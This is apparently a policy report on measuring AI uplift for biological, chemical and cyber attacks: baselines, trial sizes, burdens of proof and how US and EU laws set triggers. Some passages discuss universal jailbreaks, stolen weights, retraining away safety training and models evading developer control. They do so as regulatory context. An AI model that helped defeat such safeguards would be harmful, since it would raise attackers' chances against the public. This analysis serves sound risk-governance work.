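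But nobody can fully restore the search engine of 2021, because its index and ranking software have since changed. Archives of old web pages tend to hold little video, which the novices in the laboratory trial found especially helpful. In cybersecurity, old tools may fail against a recently patched network, so researchers would need old targets as well. The volunteers' knowledge would also still reflect what they have learned or forgotten since 2021.

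Re-measuring the baseline with new control groups every year or two would catch changes that the other methods miss. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes such measurement as expensive and time-consuming, partly because researchers have to watch participants directly. Each round would also have more contamination and refusal than the last.

Small repeat trials could also mislead. If the true baseline stayed at 6.6%, successive control groups of 76 people could easily have anywhere from 1 to 9 successes, or 1% to 12%, and an official might mistake that variation for a trend. Each round would need roughly 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 8%. The median trial discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants in total.

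The remedies work better together. An official could run one large trial with a filtered internet connection, keep the materials, and repeat the trial every few years with two smaller groups, one with the old tools and one with the new ones.

### When to change the official baseline

A regulator can measure a change in the baseline without adopting it. In the 2030 example, a new model that gives its users a 15% chance of success has a different uplift under each of three rules.

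| Updating rule | Baseline | Uplift of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the 2026 level | 5% | 10 points |
| Reset to include everything on the market | 12% | 3 points |
| Reset only for non-AI causes | 9% | 6 points |

The 9% is the original 5% plus the 4 points from better non-AI technology, assuming the new tools would have helped people with the skills of 2026 by the same amount.

A frozen baseline is the hardest to manipulate, but after 20 years, most of the apparent uplift might have nothing to do with AI. A baseline that includes everything on the market is the easiest to keep up to date, because contamination no longer matters. But it absorbs each model's effect once the model is on sale, which produces the drift that *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about. Resetting the baseline only for non-AI causes avoids both errors, if the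 official can separate those causes from AI. That requires several control groups, and every developer near the limit would have an incentive to dispute how much of the change the official attributed to AI.

### Air, medical devices and trains

The US Clean Air Act combines a fixed baseline with a shared allowance. In areas that meet national air quality standards, the baseline is roughly the concentration of a pollutant when the first company applies for a permit to build a major new source, such as a power station. New sources may raise the concentration by a limited amount, called an increment. For sulphur dioxide in most of these areas, the limit is an annual average of 20 micrograms per cubic metre above the baseline. All the new sources share this increment, so several small increases can together use it up. The total concentration must also stay within the national standard, even if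 some of the increment is left.

Under the Act, emissions from major sources on which construction began after 6 January 1975 count against the increment, even if the sources were running before the first permit application. Without that rule, a company could have raised the baseline by building early. An AI regulator would face the same loophole, and could close it by excluding from the baseline every model released after a fixed date, no matter when the baseline is measured.

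However, the increases in risk from different AI models don't add up the way emissions do. Three identical power stations emit three times as much sulphur dioxide as one. But if three equally good models each raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 15%, an attacker with all three might still have a chance close to 15%. Adding the three increases would give 30 percentage points, when the combined increase might be only about 10. To use a shared allowance, an official would have to compare people who have all the available models with the fixed baseline, and count the combined increase against the allowance once.

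American medical-device law takes the opposite approach. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can usually sell a moderate-risk device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The older device may have reached the market in the same way, and the chain can go back to products sold before Congress changed the law in May 1976. Small differences between successive devices can add up to a large difference between the first and the last.

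The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL metal hip implant through this process without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The implant's similarity to an older device had not shown that it was safe. A voluntary recall also does not by itself stop other manufacturers from using the recalled device for comparison. An AI regulator would need a clearer rule for when to remove a model from the baseline, for example after its developer withdraws it or repairs its safeguards.

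The European rail principle GAMAB also compares a new system with an existing one, but in rail a moving baseline tends to make the standard stricter. If an existing railway has 2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres and a new one achieves 1, the next railway may have to match the lower figure. With AI uplift, each more capable model raises what people can already do, so a moving baseline makes the standard looser, and copying GAMAB's wording could have the opposite effect to the one it has in rail.

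Another rule in European rail law would transfer better to AI. The EU's common method for assessing rail risks lets an engineer use an existing system as a reference only if it has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. An AI regulator could likewise admit a model to the baseline only if it would pass the current test. A competitor's reckless release would then stay out of the baseline, even if millions of people used it.

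## Deciding how much uplift is too much

A rule that allows only models that would pass today's test needs a pass mark. To set one, an official who knows that a model raises novices' success from 5% to 8% still has to decide how large an increase matters, how sure to be that it is real, and what to do when the evidence is uncertain.

### "Increased", "material", "significant" and "meaningful"

S. 5616 sets the lowest bar, because a risk need only be "increased" compared to the baseline. Taken literally, that wording covers a rise from 5% to 5.01%. Chance would also produce false increases, because people using a model that made no difference would still do better than the control group in nearly half of trials.

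Amazon's policy refers to "material" uplift, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* defines as a statistically significant increase of at least a tenth of the evaluation's scale. An official can apply this definition without debating what "material" means, but an increase of that size has no fixed relation to harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a lower chemical and biological threshold that covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential. The policy uses "significantly" in the ordinary sense of importantly, rather than in the statistical sense. A difference is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce one as large, so even a trivial difference becomes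 significant in a big enough trial. The policy gives no percentage, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a rise from 5% to 10% qualifies.

OpenAI uses "meaningful" to define dangerous help to novices and "meaningfully" to limit how far it may relax its safeguards after a competitor's reckless release. Williams and colleagues note that a company would have to decide what counts as a meaningful increase before it could apply the limit. If OpenAI decided that only a large increase was meaningful, it would loosen both the definition and the limit.

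### From an amount of harm to a limit on uplift

An official can avoid choosing an arbitrary percentage by starting with the harm that society will accept. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating limits as the probability of a specific harm where the data allow, and argues that governments and the public, not companies, should set them. Aviation already works this way, with the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, setting the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

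If the model doesn't change how many people try, the limit on uplift follows from the earlier formula for expected harm:

*largest acceptable uplift = acceptable extra harm per year ÷ (attempts per year × harm per success)*

If there are 2 attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people and the limit is 10 extra deaths a year, the largest acceptable uplift in the chance of success is 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5 percentage points. This limit applies to the whole attack, so the official would have to convert it into one for a stage that volunteers can attempt safely.

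Suppose, as in the earlier specification, that 5% of people complete the laboratory stage without the model and that anyone who completes it has a 2% chance of getting through the rest. An increase of 0.5 percentage points in the success rate for the whole attack then corresponds to an increase of 25 points in the laboratory stage (0.5 ÷ 0.02), which a trial could detect with about 35 people in each group. But the 2% is an estimate. If the true figure is 10%, the laboratory limit should be 5 points, and a model that passed with an increase of 20 points would be at four times that limit.

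The acceptable amount of harm might also depend on a model's benefits, such as new medicines. Caputo and colleagues think that regulators should eventually weigh these benefits, but that nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them with expected deaths.

### Why a small trial can miss a real increase

The *power* of a trial is the chance that it will detect an increase of a given size, if the increase exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting that they will miss such an increase one time in five. If *p₀* is the success rate without the model and *p₁* the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

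*n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²*

The 7.85 comes from combining 80% power with the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
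| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 50 |

No published trial of weapons-related skills has come close to 430 people in each group for a single task. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. If a model doubled success from 5% to 10%, a trial of that size would have only about a one-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant result. Researchers could reliably detect an increase only if the model raised success to about 20%.

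A null result from a small trial therefore doesn't show that a model gives no uplift. With only 15 teams, RAND's early trial may not have ruled out a large difference, and its p-value doesn't show how large a difference remained possible.

The confidence interval is more useful. In the laboratory trial, the interval for all three core tasks ran from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. From this null result, an official with a limit of 10 points could reasonably conclude that the AI models in the trial were below it, but an official with a limit of 5 points could not.

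Strict statistical rules make real increases easier to miss. Researchers who compare 20 outcomes and apply the usual correction for multiple comparisons need about 820 people in each group, instead of 430, to detect the same rise. Threshold Exceedance applied such a correction and also required an increase in both new and revised plans. If each of those two comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The study's groups had 35 to 49 people. Its positive finding for radiological weapons is therefore stronger evidence than its negative findings for the other three domains.

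### Two burdens of proof

When a trial can't show whether a model's uplift exceeds the limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator could restrict the model only after someone shows that its uplift is above the limit, or restrict it unless someone shows that its uplift is below the limit. The table applies both rules to invented trials, with a limit of 5 percentage points and a baseline of 5%.

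| People in each group | Success with the model | 95% confidence interval for the increase | Restrict only if excess is shown | Restrict unless excess is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | −4.6 to 8.6 points | Allow | Restrict |
| 1,000 | 7% | −0.1 to 4.1 points | Allow | Allow |
| 100 | 13% | 0.1 to 15.9 points | Allow | Restrict |
| 1,000 | 13% | 5.5 to 10.5 points | Restrict | Restrict |

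In both small trials, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. A developer benefits from a small trial under the lenient rule, because weak evidence can't show an excess, but has a reason to pay for a large one under the strict rule.

However, harmless models often fail the strict rule when trials are small. With 76 people in each group and the same limit, a model that gave no uplift would fail about 70% of the time. A regulator who banned every model that failed would mostly ban harmless ones.

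Caputo and colleagues suggest making the margin for error larger where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is worse, and putting a heavier burden of proof on anyone who wants to shrink it. An official might then use the lenient rule for attacks that deface websites and the strict one for pandemics. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin to allow for later improvements in a model, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and users who get around its safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies often leave the margin out.

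Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in scale between the model the company tested and one that might be dangerous. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because it could not predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer.

### Decisions that companies made in doubt

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model unless the company had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the danger thresholds. Claude Sonnet 3.7 met that standard, but Claude Opus 4 did not, and in May 2025 it became the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 safeguards (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

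Anthropic still released Opus 4. The safeguards were filters that check questions and answers about CBRN weapons, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and more than 100 measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. The company said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold. A strict burden of proof is easier to accept when failing to meet it leads to safeguards instead of a ban, since a false alarm uses some computing power and blocks some legitimate questions.

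OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry, though it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex for cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work that lacked stronger controls. Weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The precaution was justified in that case, but one case can't show how often such doubts turn out to be right.

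OpenAI still used its 2025 framework when it made the Astra decision, but Anthropic had already changed its approach. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for models at the lower chemical and biological threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this commitment applies regardless of what competitors do.

A higher threshold covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist whose skills only a few hundred people in the world can match. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

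Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. But replacing a specialist seems harder than helping a team, since a model might save the team a year of work and still leave it needing the specialist.

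The wording of a threshold can determine whether a model crosses it. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. A regulator whose limit was "significant uplift" for such attackers could have concluded from the same evidence that the model had crossed it.

The strict burden also becomes less informative as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. If evaluators have the same difficulty with weapons, every new model will need the stronger safeguards by default, and the trials will no longer help distinguish between models.

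### Testing with safeguards on and off

A trial's result also depends on whether the volunteers' model has its safeguards on. Researchers who turn them off measure the help available to someone who gets around the safeguards, while those who leave them on measure the help an ordinary user can get from the product at that time.

A study that finds no uplift is more reassuring if the model's safeguards were off, because a model that doesn't help when it answers everything is unlikely to help when it refuses some questions. The laboratory trial's null result is more informative because the trial used models without the usual filters. If people gain from a model with its safeguards on, the same model without them probably helps at least as much.

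The remaining combinations are harder to interpret. Uplift with the safeguards off shows that the model needs them, but not whether they work. No uplift with the safeguards on could mean that the model isn't capable, or that the volunteers didn't try hard to defeat the filter, which a determined attacker might spend weeks on.

An official can combine the two measurements if *b* is the share of attackers who get around the safeguards:

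*uplift from the released model = b × uplift with safeguards off + (1 − b) × uplift with safeguards on*

If the uplift is 10 points with the safeguards off and 1 point with them on, and 20% of attackers get around them, the released model's average uplift is 2.8 points, which is within a limit of 5. If someone then publishes an easy way to defeat the safeguards and the share of attackers who get around them rises to 80%, the average becomes 8.2 points, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to prevent this. They focus on "universal jailbreaks", which reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions, rather than on blocking every isolated fact.

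Theft has a similar effect, because a thief can run the model without the company's filters. A stolen copy of the model in the Threshold Exceedance study would keep the extra safety training but not the updated filter, and the thief could undo much of that training by retraining the model. The reassuring follow-up test is therefore little evidence that a stolen copy would be safe.

For a model with open weights, the relevant result is the uplift measured with safeguards off. Even that may be an underestimate, since users can train the model further on dangerous material. Caputo and colleagues argue that as long as people can remove or get around safeguards, some highly capable systems may carry unacceptable risk whatever protections their developers add. A regulator could therefore allow a company to offer a model on its own servers but forbid it to publish the weights.

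### Whether marginal risk excuses a rising total

The limit discussed so far applies to what one model adds. Critics object that a regulator could approve every model under such a limit while the total danger kept growing, as in the earlier example of ten releases. A fixed baseline prevents that kind of build-up across releases, but it doesn't prevent growth in the number of attackers or in the harm each can do.

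One reply is that absolute risk is much harder to measure. Williams and colleagues, who criticize comparisons with competitors, accept this. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Researchers can sometimes compare two situations well without knowing the probability of disaster in either. For example, a trial might show that a model doubles novices' success rate, even if nobody knows how many novices will attempt an attack.

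Companies also reply that no single developer controls the total risk. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy, which had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

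This may be a good reason for one company not to act alone, but it doesn't make the total acceptable. If five similar developers together cause 100 expected deaths a year, each can say it is responsible for only 20, but the total is still 100. The argument is also much weaker for a regulator with authority over all five, since it can require them to act together. Even the regulator can't control the whole total, though, because it can't control foreign developers.

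Anthropic's current policy is meant to account for both absolute and marginal risk. The company promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. These requirements are useful checks on the company's reasoning, but they don't set a level at which the total risk would be too high.

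### Adding a ceiling on the total

A regulator could combine a limit on each model's uplift with a ceiling on total risk. Suppose the ceiling is 100 expected deaths a year from deliberate epidemics, the present total is 90, and no model may add more than 15. A new model that would add 12 is within the uplift limit, but it would raise the total to 102, which is above the ceiling.

The regulator wouldn't have to reject the new model. The companies already on the market might strengthen their safeguards, or the government might require closer screening of DNA orders, which the forecasters surveyed earlier expected to reduce the risk considerably. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget" that would help with this choice. Evaluators estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, and a company can use any combination that brings the risk down far enough. Without a rule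 for sharing the work, though, the newest developer would have to offset risks that earlier developers had created.

A ceiling is hard to apply because nobody knows the present total precisely. The 77 forecasters and specialists surveyed about human-caused outbreaks disagreed so widely that some could consider a given ceiling distant and others could consider it long exceeded. For biological threats, a ceiling would work better as a prompt for a broad review every year or two than as a test for one model.

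Cyberattacks suit a numerical ceiling better. Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause minor attacks on weak systems before major attacks on strong ones, and organisations already report many incidents. Each year, an official could compare the reported damage with the forecast and correct the forecast before the worst attacks became possible.

A separate ceiling for each domain would also prevent developers from using a reduced risk in one domain to justify an added risk in another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes an established principle that a new risk can be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it, and notes that nobody has settled how to combine the different risks of an AI model. Under a single ceiling, a developer could argue that its model prevents so many cyberattacks that some extra help with biological weapons is acceptable.

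## How laws and bills turn uplift into a trigger

A limit on uplift has no legal force until a law sets a consequence for exceeding it. S. 5616 would have linked a baseline to a possible ban only indirectly, because the baseline would have shaped the evaluation, but the official deciding on a ban would have applied a different test.

### From evaluation to prohibition in S. 5616

The U.S. Senate bill would have required anyone who wanted to deploy a covered model to first run the government's evaluation, which compares the risks from the model's outputs with the baseline, and then send the Under Secretary the results and a written notice. The Under Secretary could choose whether to open a review. Any review had to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice, but the bill set no deadline for accepting it.

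During the review, the Under Secretary would have assessed the results with standardised rubrics, checked that the developer had followed the bill's other rules, and decided whether the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" against dangerous outputs. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, the Under Secretary could have prohibited its deployment. The office would have had five days after finishing the review to tell the developer its decision, and would have had to explain any ban.

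The ban therefore depends on how well the developer has reduced the risk, and the bill sets no amount of uplift that would trigger one. Even the rubrics assess whether the model has enough safeguards. A model that raised novices' success from 5% to 25% could pass if the Under Secretary trusted its filters, while one that raised it only to 6% could fail if it had no filters. Read literally, the bill would allow a ban on a model with no measured uplift, because the prohibition clause doesn't mention the baseline. A developer could reply that Congress would not have ordered the comparison if officials were free to ignore it.

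The Under Secretary could have put a number in the rubrics or the regulations, both due within a year of enactment. But a number in a regulation is slow to change. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, points out that an agency must give public notice, take comments and state its reasons before it rewrites binding requirements. Khan adds that evaluators have no agreed method for measuring CBRN or cyber capability, so an early number might also be wrong.

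A developer could change a prohibited model and request another review, which the Under Secretary had to carry out within 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that sought a second review and then appealed might wait about nine months for a final decision (90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days). Models below the 10^26 line would have improved in the meantime, and the bill doesn't specify whether the second review should use the old baseline or a new one.

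Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. The Under Secretary could also have fined violators of the Act or its regulations up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could have asked a federal court to enforce them.

The prison term applies only once a ban exists, and the bill doesn't expressly require a developer to wait while a review is under way. The Commerce Department could have closed that gap with rules on timing. A harder problem is that the bill seems to give the office no power to ban a model if its uplift is discovered after release, because each review begins with a notice from someone "seeking to deploy" a model. The bill also doesn't restrict what a company does with a dangerous model internally, since "deploy" means giving access to people outside the company.

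### Definitions that contain a baseline

California's SB 53 puts its comparison in a definition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

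The law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

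"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not whether an attacker could have found it elsewhere. Under a separate exclusion, information from a model doesn't count if it is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model".

California's law defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability, with no minimum computing power, so even a small chatbot can't serve as a comparison source. Under S. 5616, by contrast, the comparison person could use any model below the 10^26 threshold. A California developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot, so the baseline doesn't rise as companies release more chatbots. Specialised biological design tools may not meet the definition, however, and would then count as public sources.

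This baseline matters little in California because SB 53 gives the state no power to block a release. Developers must publish reports on their models, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. Computing power and company revenue determine who has these duties. Uplift affects only what the developer must assess and disclose. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

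The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of California's definition but would let the federal government suspend models. It replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and covers cyber weapons as well as CBRN weapons. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

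The addition closes a gap in SB 53. That law's definition doesn't cover a cyberattack in which a criminal directs every step on a model's advice, because the criminal supplies the human oversight. The federal bill would cover the attack if the model had helped to develop or release a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define.

The sponsors' summary of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, uses the phrase "assistance not otherwise publicly available", but the bill itself omits "otherwise". Without that word, the bill might exempt a model simply because it is on sale, since help from a chatbot that anyone can buy is publicly available in the ordinary sense. "Otherwise" avoids this absurd result by pointing to sources other than the model itself. A court would start from the text of the bill, not the summary.

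Neither version makes clear whether a rival's chatbot counts as publicly available help. The bill repeats California's exclusion, including its limit to sources other than foundation models, but an exclusion only removes risks that the main definition covers. A developer could argue that the main definition doesn't cover a risk if a rival's chatbot gives the same assistance, because that assistance is then publicly available. The government could reply that this reading makes the exclusion's limit almost pointless. The bill has a post-AI baseline on the developer's reading and a baseline without general-purpose AI on the government's.

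The answer would have much larger consequences than in California. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is "present or impending". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The power would also cover models already on sale, altered versions of them and later models trained largely on their outputs. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

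Outside emergencies, the largest developers would hire licensed verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each verifier would propose its own measures and methods when applying for a licence. Unless the government's minimum requirements covered the baseline, two verifiers could choose different baselines and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The single evaluation in S. 5616 was supposed to prevent this.

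The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the same areas. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If enacted as written, the bill could replace California's fairly clear comparison with the disputed one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from releasing "otherwise publicly available information". A model that evades human control counts only if it does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", with no stated baseline for measuring the increase. Illinois bill SB 3261 repeats California's exclusion (Illinois General Assembly). The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315,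 which ML Strategies describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess CBRN and cyberattack risks, which the code describes partly as a significant lowering of the barriers facing malicious actors. The code doesn't set a baseline date or set of tools for measuring that change, and each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign, and the European Commission can fine developers that breach them.

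### Triggers based on harm or capability

Anthropic's draft federal bill sets an absolute threshold of harm. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report of October 2026, says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, which leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

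This test has no stated baseline, but an official would need one. To show that the model poses the risk, the department would have to persuade the judge that an attack is more likely or more harmful with the model than without it. If 1,000 people could already carry out the attack and the model adds one more, very little of the risk of 50 deaths comes from the model.

The harm threshold also excludes damage spread over many incidents. Suppose a model lets criminals carry out 10,000 extra ransom attacks that each cause $200,000 in damage. The damage totals $2 billion, but no single attack comes close to the $1 billion that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require. A June 2026 discussion draft by two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, did not require the harm to come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, but the July bill does.

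The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, focuses on what a model can do. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, and the agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. MeriTalk mentions no comparison with existing tools, so a model that only repeated textbook information might count as assisting unless the regulations added one.

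The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, not counting analysis, so the NSA wouldn't have time to recruit a new control group for each model. It would have to keep a baseline ready or rely on tests of the model alone.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, uses a trigger that doesn't require measuring uplift. It would ban anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a Department of Energy testing programme. Failure to comply would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, whatever the tests found (congress.wiki).

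| Law or bill | What it compares the model with | Absolute harm threshold | Strongest consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | A person without a covered model | No | Ban on deployment | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Public sources other than foundation models | Yes | Fines | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publicly available information | Yes | Fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
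| EU code of practice | Existing barriers, with no date | No | Fines under the AI Act | In use; signing is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Publicly available assistance | Yes | Suspension | In House committees |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing stated | Yes | Suspension by a judge | Private draft |
| American AI Security Act | Nothing stated | Not reported | Conditions on deployment | In House committees |

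The federal government already intervenes without a statute that sets a trigger. CNA reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for voluntary government testing before release and rules out any mandatory licence. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would limit who in the government can halt a model and on what grounds.

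### Proving that information was already public

A public-information exclusion is much harder to apply to a plan that a model assembles from many sources than to a single fact, such as the boiling point of a chemical. If a novice attacker needs 20 facts from published papers and has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they will find all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A model that supplies the whole list raises this to 100%, although each fact was already public.

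Under S. 5616, an evaluator would count this as uplift, because the bill measures what a person can do. Under SB 53, the exclusion covers everything the model provided if each fact only has to be public on its own "in a substantially similar form". If the complete list has to be public in that form, the exclusion applies only if someone had published a similar list. The second reading fits the quoted words better, because a list in one place is a different form from facts scattered across 20 papers.

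The exclusion also applies to "information", whereas the main definition concerns "assistance". A novice who uploads a photograph of a failed experiment and learns what went wrong has received help that was not in any library. A developer might show that a textbook covers the same mistake, but the novice would have had to recognise it before looking it up.

"Publicly accessible" also leaves unclear how much effort it can take to get a source. A paper behind a $40 paywall probably qualifies. A stolen document on a criminal forum and a pamphlet that survives in one foreign archive are also accessible to anyone who knows where to look. A developer could have a team of specialists search for years to find such a source after the fact, which an ordinary attacker could not do.

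As under S. 5616, text copied from a chatbot onto a website raises a question here. The website is arguably "a source other than a foundation model", so a model's answers could become exempt once someone posted them online, unless the regulator accepted only sources from before the model's release.

To defend itself by proving that its model revealed nothing new, a developer might have to file a list of the best public sources on making a weapon, and that list could be dangerous. A court could seal it, but then outsiders couldn't check the developer's claim.

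An official could replace some of this argument with a test, such as giving 50 people with the relevant training one day to find the information without AI. If 45 succeed, the information is public in practice. If only 2 succeed, the model has made it much easier to get, even though it was already on the internet. The official should tell the searchers the attacker's goal but not the model's answer, since knowing exactly what to look for would make the search easier.

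### What counts as a material contribution

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This condition matters most for cyberattacks, in which a model may direct ordinary hacking tools. To test a developer's claim that the tools did the damage, an evaluator could run the same simulated attack with the tools alone. If the success rate falls from 30% with the model to 28% without it, the model contributed little. A fall to 5% would be strong evidence that it contributed materially.

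None of the three laws gives a percentage. One possible standard comes from American lawsuits over toxic chemicals, in which some courts have asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. If *p₀* is the success rate without the model and *p₁* the rate with it, then, in a simple case where the model only adds successes:

*share of successes due to the model = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁*

If a model raises its users' success rate from 5% to 12%, about 58% of their successes are due to the model. If it raises the rate from 20% to 24%, the share is about 17%. The share exceeds half only when the model more than doubles the success rate, so under a doubling rule, any given successful attack by a user would more likely than not be due to the model.

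But "materially contribute" probably requires less than that. A person can contribute to a harm without being its main cause, as in the asbestos cases mentioned earlier. A doubling rule could also exempt models that help skilled attackers, since no model can double a success rate already above 50%.

The definitions also require a foreseeable and material risk that the model *will* contribute to a disaster, so a regulator has to judge both how likely the disaster is and how much the model would contribute. The original version of the RAISE Act set a narrower standard, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). A 1% yearly chance of a mass poisoning could well be foreseeable and material without being probable in the ordinary sense.

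### Going to court over a secret baseline

A developer whose model the government has halted will want to challenge the baseline. It might argue that the control group was too weak, the trial too short or the list of permitted tools out of date. The government could disclose enough about most biological and cyber trials for the developer to argue these points usefully, but it may keep the tasks, answers and grades secret in trials of nuclear weapon design.

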